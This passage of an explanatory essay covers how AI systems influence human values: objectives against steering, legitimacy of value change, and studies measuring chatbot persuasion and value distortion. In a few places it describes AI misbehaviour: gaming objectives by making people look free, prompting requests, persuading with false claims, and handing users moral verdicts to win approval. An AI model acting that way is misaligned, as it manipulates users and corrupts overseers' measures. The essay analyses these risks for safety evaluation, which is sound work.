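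A baseline without any AI avoids this, but it describes a world that no longer exists. A teacher may have changed her mind about punishment after a chatbot helped her understand the research, then discussed it with colleagues who had never used one and who changed their minds too. If an AI is scored against a forecast of the world without AI, the colleagues' new views count as damage, and the AI could improve its score by undoing them. A baseline that starts from people's values today and removes only future AI influence would leave those views alone, but it would also accept any changes earlier AI systems had caused, including by manipulation.

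### Judging the process instead of the distance

Someone who objects to steering may not care how far people's values move. The voter welcomed even large changes that came from argument and experience. An objective based on how values change, rather than how far, might serve her wish better.

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change and ties legitimacy to self-determination. Her model of legitimate change is an aspirational pursuit, in which a person works to become someone who cares about something new, such as a kind of music she can't yet appreciate. Ammann supports this account with two ideas of freedom. A person is free in the first sense if nobody has arbitrary power over her, and in the second to the extent that she has shaped her own life.

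In practice, an AI can check whether Ana started the change herself, whether she could stop or turn back, whether anyone could interfere without having to answer for it, and whether she can still notice when she has gone wrong. A cult fails most of these tests even if its members' values end up close to where they began, and a good university course may pass them while changing a student's values a great deal.

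Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change is also a harm. People who want the freedom to revise their own values should want others to have it, and they would want a society that protected this freedom if they didn't know their place in it. She also uses John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what matters, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. Freezing everyone's values in the running example would therefore wrong Luis, who wants to change.

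AI can obstruct change without anyone intending it. Ammann builds on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. For example, a student who values learning starts to pay attention to her grades. Grades leave out curiosity and wisdom, so she gradually stops noticing these, and then has no way to discover what her grades are missing. An AI that screens job applicants by a firm's written criteria can cause the same problem for the firm. A person reading the applications might notice an unusual applicant and realise that the criteria were wrong, but an AI that applies them more strictly will pass over that applicant. An AI that stored Ana's concern for animals as 0.8 and acted strictly on that number would run the same risk. She might care about wild animals as well as farmed ones, or come to, and a single number can't represent that difference.

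This account is harder to write into an objective than a distance is, because someone has to decide what counts as being able to turn back, and an AI that is rewarded for people's freedom has a reason to make them look free. But the account does not depend on a forecast. Observers do not need to know what Ana would have valued otherwise to check whether she chose her sources and could stop at any time.

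It also helps decide whether requested help is steering. The help Luis wants counts as an influence of 0.2 when measured from his unsteered path, the same as if the AI moved him against his will. But it is legitimate by the standard of self-determination, provided he knows what the AI is doing and can stop it. Ana's request for help to reflect is less clear because she has not chosen a result. If the AI picks her reading to lead her to a particular result, it is steering her even though she asked for help, but it probably isn't if it offers a wide choice and lets her pick.

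Designers could exempt requested changes from any penalty on influence, but an AI would then have an incentive to prompt people to ask for changes. The exemption would have to cover only requests that the AI had no part in producing, which may be hard to establish for someone who talks to it every day. Granting separate requests can also produce an overall result that nobody requested. If all ten people ask the same AI to help them reflect, and it always starts with the same arguments, they may all end at 0.6. Each of them asked for help, but the voter, who cares what happens to her society, could still object.

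### How values can grow without wandering

Some people want to keep growing morally as well as to be free from steering. They see this growth as part of who they are and would feel diminished if their values stopped changing. Armstrong asks how an AI could honour this wish without letting values take a random walk, in which each step goes in a direction unrelated to the last. A random walk can change a person's values a great deal without any moral growth. If a value moves by 0.05 each year in a random direction, its typical distance from the start is about 0.05 × √10 = 0.16 after ten years and 0.5 after a hundred, which is half the scale.

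He thinks several kinds of growth pose no problem. People can gain skill and knowledge while their basic values stay the same. If someone's values are conditional, learning new facts can also look like moral learning. For example, someone who would favour anarchism if it made people flourish most can become an anarchist by studying the evidence. Society's overall direction may also improve if society starts to take everyone's preferences into account, even if no individual changes.

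These examples don't cover someone who wants her basic values to develop in ways she can't predict. Armstrong considers giving the AI a schedule that makes people less selfish over time, but regards this as a cheat because everyone already knows where their values will end up. He prefers letting values change freely within limits people set beforehand. For example, Ana might let her view move anywhere between 0.5 and 1 while ruling out indifference to cruelty.

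An AI could satisfy a wish for the possibility of change by allowing people's values to change in principle while making sure that they never did. People whose values change also waste effort, because they abandon projects that their earlier values favoured. An effective AI would therefore tend to discourage change unless its objective rewarded it. Armstrong suggests treating this wasted effort as something people accept for the sake of a process they value, much as a climber accepts a slower way up a mountain. The objective would have to include this acceptance, because an AI whose objective leaves it out will find ways to avoid the waste.

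### Who may shape the values of the future

These methods restrain an AI that influences people gradually. A powerful enough AI could settle what future generations value, and writers on AI disagree about whether anyone should use it to do so. Soares (2022), in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, argues that whoever builds such an AI must not lock in present moral opinions, whether their own or everyone's. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago. He also rejects doing nothing, because he expects someone else's AI to destroy the world otherwise. The builders should instead remove the immediate danger, then leave the question of what to value to a process that allows moral growth. He thinks that if they do this properly, it shouldn't matter who they are.

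A commenter replied that no such process is neutral, and neither is any method of reflection. The commenter thought even a good process will show its designers' values, which is acceptable as long as they admit it. Another participant answered that human brains are similar and that people have come to agree on important questions such as slavery. This participant thought disagreements about ice cream don't matter, because people can live differently.

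The commenter seems right about neutrality, but the designer can still affect the outcome more in some processes than in others. If Ana sets everyone's values directly, they end at 0.8, and if one of the six does it, they end at 0.2. If each of them designed a public debate instead, and the debates ended at 0.5 and 0.45, the difference due to the designer would fall from 0.6 to 0.05. A non-steering preference could reasonably be a preference for a process that makes this difference small, even though no process makes it zero.

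In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis worried that one generation would learn to control human nature and so decide what all later generations will value. A few hundred "conditioners" would rule billions of people not yet born. Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis thought they passed on a moral law that they also had to obey. He compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners would recognise no such law, so they would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

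Carlsmith takes the worry seriously, partly because people who work on AI alignment could end up in the conditioners' position. He agrees that anyone who doubts objective morality has trouble saying how moral argument differs from propaganda. One answer is to influence people only in ways they would endorse given their own values. But young children don't yet have settled values, so a parent teaching a child to share can't first check whether the child would, on reflection, despise sharing.

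An objective that penalizes distance from a person's present values is undefined for someone who has no values yet, and the path a child would take without the AI's steering still includes whatever parents, schools and advertisers would have taught her. An AI tutor therefore needs some standard for upbringing and can't simply promise to leave the child as it found her. The most it can do to respect a preference against steering is to let the people already responsible for the child set that standard.

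Carlsmith's main reply to Lewis is that shaping the future need not be tyranny. Choosing which people will exist differs from changing people who already do. Someone who creates a person who loves joy, rather than one who cares only about making paperclips, does not interfere with an existing person's mind. The new person would also be as free as anybody else. He would think and choose for himself, and his freedom would not depend on whether his values came from another person's decision or from blind causes. Carlsmith does not claim that this settles every question about tyranny.

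The reply answers the charge that future people would be slaves, but not the voter's objection. She objects to anyone choosing in advance what her society will believe, even if the people who hold those beliefs in fifty years are free.

The economist Robin Hanson objects to non-steering for a different reason. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he points out that people fear mind control more than almost anything, but let their cultures' deepest values change quickly with nobody in charge. In his lifetime, religion and patriotism have declined, parents have started giving children far more attention, and national cultures have begun to merge into a global one. People copy these changes from those they consider prestigious. Hanson thinks most possible cultures would be harsh and dysfunctional. In his view, older cultures worked because harsh competition had weeded out the ones that didn't,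 and today's cultures are drifting away from them with nothing to guide the change. If he is right, an AI that protects unsteered change in values may be protecting a slow decline.

His post is mostly suspicion. It lists changes that many people consider improvements, but doesn't show that any of them has made a society work less well. It does show that letting values change without steering isn't automatically the safe choice. People's tendency to copy those with prestige also blurs the line between steering and drift, since they may come to admire an AI and copy its values even if it never tries to persuade them.

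Someone could accept Hanson's warning and still want the AI to stay out unless the drift became terrible. A simple penalty can't represent this preference. Suppose Ana has the AI minimize |0.8 − v| + λ|v − b| for each person, where v is the value the person ends up with and b is where that person would have drifted. Moving someone 0.1 from b toward 0.8 always lowers the first term by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1λ. If λ is above 1, the AI never steers, and if λ is below 1, it always steers all the way to 0.8, however good or bad the drift is.

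Squaring the first term makes large departures from 0.8 count for more. An AI that minimizes (0.8 − v)² + λ|v − b|, with λ at 1.2, leaves the six alone if they would drift to 0.3. If they would drift to 0, it moves them up only to 0.2. Ana's values still define what counts as terrible, and any of the six could write the same formula with 0.2 in place of 0.8.

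## Checking what an AI does to people's values

An AI may change people's values in ways nobody intended, no matter how carefully a designer writes its objective. When Farquhar and colleagues removed a recommender's incentive to change its users' interests, those interests kept drifting. Someone therefore has to measure people's values while they use an AI, and what to measure depends on which preference the AI is supposed to serve.

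### What to measure for each preference

To check an own-change preference, evaluators need to ask the person about the change both before the AI has had any influence and some time after. The later answer isn't enough by itself, because the change can affect it. Bob, for example, would have objected to becoming a conspiracy theorist but is glad once he is one. It also helps to ask the second time only after the person has gone a few weeks without the AI, because his approval may depend on hearing from it every day.

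For a convergence preference, evaluators should measure how far people's values are from a target. They should write down Ana's target at the start, or the AI could reduce the distance by changing her target. They should also question the other nine people in private, where people have less reason to conform.

To check a non-steering preference, researchers measure how far people's values depart from the baseline, the course those values would have taken without the AI. Nobody can observe that course for someone who uses the AI, but a comparison group can provide an estimate. Suppose researchers found many groups like the ten people and gave the AI to a random half of the groups. If the six end up at an average of 0.3 in the groups without the AI and 0.5 in the groups with it, the AI has moved them by 0.2 on average. Researchers should assign whole groups instead of individuals, because people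 who use the AI talk to people who don't. The average can't show whether the AI steered any particular person.

The average can also stay the same when people's values change. Without an AI, the six end at 0.3 and the four at 0.8, for a mean of (6 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.5. If an AI moved all ten people to 0.5, the mean would still be 0.5, but the standard deviation would fall from 0.245 to 0. Anyone who cares what happens to society as a whole, like the voter, would want evaluators to measure both the mean and the spread. Neither would change if two people swapped places, so evaluators also need to follow the same people over time.

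### Can a chatbot change moral judgements?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants read short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each one was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above the midpoint of 5 and for strictness if it was below. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Participants rated the cases again straight afterwards, and 47 of them returned to rate the cases once more 14 to 16 days later.

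| Cases | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (the same 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The persuasive chatbot moved ratings in both directions, and the changes were still there two weeks later. The immediate effects were large, at 0.74 standard deviations for leniency and 1.58 for strictness. Teng and colleagues also write that the effects strengthened over the two weeks, but their ratings give little support for this. After the first day, ratings fell by another 0.17 in both the leniency cases and the neutral cases, so the shift towards leniency relative to the neutral cases stayed at 0.47. The further rise in the strictness cases was not statistically significant.

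A bigger worry is that the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nobody has talked to them in between. The neutral cases can't be used to measure this tendency, because their average rating was close to the middle from the start. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation for the changes. A future experiment could avoid the problem by choosing the direction of the chatbot's argument at random for each case, so that about half the arguments pushed away from the middle.

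The experiment measured judgements of a few specific cases, although the paper's title refers to "values". Someone could become more lenient about the manager because the chatbot offered an excuse for him, and still care as much about fairness as before. Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, and those ratings changed less, and less consistently. The researchers note that the chatbot was not instructed to target punishment, and that earlier work treats it as a separate kind of response. Even so, a deep change in someone's values would probably affect their answers to more than one question.

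Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, since a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade her and still like it. But it suggests that evaluators would learn little by asking users how they felt about an AI that had been trying to change their moral judgements.

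### How persuasive AI is, and for how long

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the results are measured relative to that group.

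The AI shifted people's views by about 12.9 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers and 8.3 for 56 elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

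The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how to beat it. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

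If Ana has an AI persuade the others and wants them to be right, not just to agree with her, a falling distance to 0.8 is weak evidence of success, because false claims may have caused it. Evaluators would also have to test what people now believe about farms. The experiment with the slower AI suggests that, as well as capping how many people an AI contacts, a designer could cap how much it writes to each of them, which would bring it closer to what a well-prepared human can do.

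The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. In the three experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 people repeated their ratings, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

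A measurement taken straight after a conversation can therefore greatly overstate lasting change, here by a factor of almost seven. But if researchers wait ten months to measure, someone may already have voted or given money while the effect was strong. It is also unclear how the effects add up for someone who talks to an AI every day. Twenty conversations might leave a change of twenty times 1.9 points, or hardly more than one conversation does, and an experiment with one conversation per topic can't show which.

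The experiments also measured attitudes to policies, which can change while values stay the same. A person might come to support stricter rules for farms only because she has learned that they cost less than she thought. An evaluator could check whether her values changed too by asking how she would rate the rules if they cost what she used to believe. The participants were volunteers, paid to stay in a text conversation with a stranger or a machine trying to persuade them. The experiments show what an AI can do when somebody tells it to persuade, which may be quite different from what an ordinary assistant does.

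### What happens in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, were at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers saw only rates and summaries.

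They were looking for conversations that might lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or to actions that don't fit their values. The second kind is the most relevant here. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows that the forest matters ecologically, but while talking to an AI she comes under pressure, without realising it, to put economic needs first. Her judgement is distorted even though her facts are right. If she had weighed the same considerations herself and reached the same conclusion, that would presumably count as moral learning.

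So the distinction depends on whether the judgement is authentic, which is rarely clear from a transcript because it rarely shows what someone valued before. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for distortion, which for value judgements means how far the user hands them over to the AI. They rated a conversation "none" if the AI helped the user clarify her own values and offered several perspectives. They rated it "moderate" if she regularly asked the AI to decide what is right, for example whether she is a good person, and "severe" if she did this systematically. In typical cases, users asked who was in the wrong in a relationship, the AI called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative", and the users accepted the verdict, rarely pushing back.

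Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements. Including moderate cases and the potential to distort beliefs or actions, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in those about software development. To find actual distortion, the researchers looked for signs in the conversation, such as a user saying he regretted sending a message the AI had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and no distorted value judgements.

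That zero is hard to interpret. For value judgements, the method relies mainly on people recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed might see nothing to regret, just as Bob doesn't. The researchers also had no confirmed example to test this classifier on, so nobody knows whether it would have detected one. They acknowledge that finding no cases doesn't mean there were none.

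The rates also don't show how often people learn something. Someone who reasoned their way to a better view of animals would presumably get the same "none" as someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet. Researchers can't count moral learning from a single transcript. They would need to know what people valued beforehand and why, whether they could explain the change in their own words, and whether they still agreed with it months later.

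### How far to trust a model's ratings

Sharma and colleagues compared the main classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, with a human who rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The two gave the same rating 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because there are only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level in every case that wasn't severe.

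When severe cases are rare, most of the conversations a classifier rates as severe can also be mistakes. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 is severe and the classifier catches every one, but it also wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations, it would flag about 500 correctly and 1,000 wrongly, so two thirds of its severe ratings would be wrong. The researchers can't tell from the 50 test conversations whether this happens, because they deliberately included more severe ones than ordinary use would produce. The method also misses some cases, because a smaller model first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant. In a separate test, it removed 12% of those that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

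The classifier is also from the same model family as the assistant. If both treat a moral verdict as common sense, the classifier may fail to flag cases where the assistant imposes it. The researchers warn against treating their figures as more than a broad picture. Comparisons within the study, such as relationships versus software, seem more reliable than any single rate, because an error that affects both sides equally matters less.

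Users' ratings would have been a worse guide. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. An AI trained to earn approval might therefore learn to give verdicts. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite such behaviour. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so training for those general aims did not protect people's own judgement on these prompts.

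### Slow change across a population

Studying one conversation at a time can't reveal a change that takes years. The simulated society of Tomašev and colleagues, in which each assistant pulls its user towards a running average of her past values, is an attempt to work out what such a change might look like. The full model adds circumstances that change and call for different values. Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's picture of them and E the values that would suit present circumstances. They change at the rates

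dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast the user adjusts to circumstances by herself, and λ is how fast the assistant learns.

Suppose E moves at a constant speed s. After long enough, V and M move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. The second equation then gives λ(V − M) = s, so the assistant's picture is s/λ behind the user. Putting this into the first equation gives s = −αs/λ + w(E − V), and therefore

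E − V = s(1 + α/λ) / w.

With s = 0.01, w = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a user's values are 0.1 behind her circumstances if her assistant doesn't pull on them, and 0.5 behind if it has a pull of 0.2. The same result holds for the average of a population if everyone faces the same circumstances and people influence each other equally. When one friend pulls another's values up, the other pulls hers down by the same amount, so their influence on each other doesn't change the average.

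Checking whether the assistant understands its user would therefore miss the problem. This check compares M with V, and the gap between them is s/λ = 0.2 whether the pull is 0 or 0.2. In the model, people use their assistants less when the assistant's picture of them is inaccurate. A stronger pull doesn't make that picture any worse in the long run, so it gives them no reason to stop. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the user and her assistant agree with each other while both fall behind.

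A short study would miss it as well. The table follows the equations for a user and an assistant who both start fully adjusted.

| Steps | Lag without the pull | Lag with a pull of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.267 |
| In the long run | 0.1 | 0.5 |

After ten steps the difference is only 0.013, which few surveys could detect. The effect builds slowly because the assistant can hold the user back only once its picture of the user's values is out of date.

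Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users with 60 separate values each. A stronger pull from the assistant left users with values less suited to their circumstances, and they took longer to recover from a sudden change, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one simulation of 150 steps, users whose assistants pulled at 0.1 recovered quickly from a very large change, while users whose assistants pulled at 0.5 stayed badly adjusted and kept using them.

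The researchers call this value lock-in. But they also prove that their basic model always returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, so people do catch up if circumstances stop changing. The basic model therefore produces delay, which may be bad enough if it lasts a generation but is a different problem from values that can't change at all.

The model comes closer to lock-in when it is extended so that people's values partly shape their circumstances, through laws and institutions. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05 and the other numbers stay the same, circumstances move at 0.0067 a step without the pull and 0.0029 with it. The users' lag is 0.14 instead of 0.5, so an evaluator who looked only at the lag would think things had improved, even though the whole society had slowed down. A comparison group in the same country wouldn't reveal the slowdown either, since its members live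 under the same institutions.

Assistants can also hold people back by controlling what they learn about the world. If half of what a user learns about her circumstances is filtered through the assistant's picture of her, the lag rises from 0.1 to 0.4 without any direct pull, and from 0.5 to 1.2 with a pull of 0.2. So it may be worth measuring where people get their information as well as what they value.

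### Whether the lag is a bad thing

In the model, E is optimal in the sense that these values bring people the most benefit in present circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues admit that circumstances can change for the worse, for instance when protections for human rights erode. In a country that is becoming a dictatorship, the values that bring people the most benefit may include obedience. An assistant that kept people attached to their old values might then be helping them, so the lag is a drawback only to someone who thinks E is worth following.

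A person with a non-steering preference doesn't have to settle this. She can ignore E and compare users who have the assistant with users who don't. In the first example, users with the assistant end up 0.5 behind and users without it end up 0.1 behind, so the assistant has moved people 0.4 from where they would have been. If she objects to any AI having that much influence, she will object whichever direction counts as progress.

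The assumption causes more trouble in the remedy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should reduce its pull when its user is far from E and restore it once she has caught up. In their simulation, this wasn't enough on its own, because the assistant's picture of her still reflected her old values and it drew her back to them when the pull returned. It worked when the assistant also learned faster during the change. But the assistant would have to estimate which values suit the circumstances. It would then hold people to their current values more firmly when it considered those values suitable, which is a mild form of steering. The researchers say that a real system would need some substitute for the distance from E, and whoever chose the substitute would be choosing the direction of the steering.

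A simpler remedy is to have assistants learn faster all the time. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the lag from 0.5 to 0.2 and requires no judgment about E. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could make the system swing back and forth. It would also make the assistant treat a passing mood as a change in values, so there must be a limit to how fast it should learn.

Neither remedy helps if developers train every assistant to favour the same values. Suppose one group's circumstances call for 0.2 and another's for 0.8, and the developer's own values are at 0.5. If each assistant's picture is drawn equally to the developer's values and its user's, the pull of 0.2 brings the groups to 0.35 and 0.65. This halves the gap between the groups, but with six people in the first and four in the second, the average rises only from 0.44 to 0.47, so only a measure of spread would catch this kind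 of change.

### Warning signs

Each of these signs could have other causes, so seeing one is a reason to recheck the objective but does not prove that the objective is wrong.

| Warning sign | What it would suggest about the objective |
|---|---|
| People are glad of changes that they objected to beforehand | It scores the AI by the values people end up with, as in Bob's case |
| Users' values move towards whatever is easiest to satisfy | It rewards satisfaction without measuring influence against a baseline |
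| Users change less than similar people who don't have the AI | It relies on their past values, or the AI learns their new ones too slowly |
| The average stays the same but the spread shrinks | It draws everyone towards one point, such as the developer's values |
| More people agree with the target, but they know no more about the subject or believe more falsehoods about it | It rewards agreement, whether or not people are right |
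| Agreement peaks when evaluators measure it and fades within months | It counts what people say at that moment, so the AI has reason to keep returning to them |
| People ask for more and more moral verdicts and rate the answers highly | It rewards short-term approval |
| Requests for help with changing one's values follow suggestions from the AI | It exempts requested changes from a penalty without checking who prompted the request |
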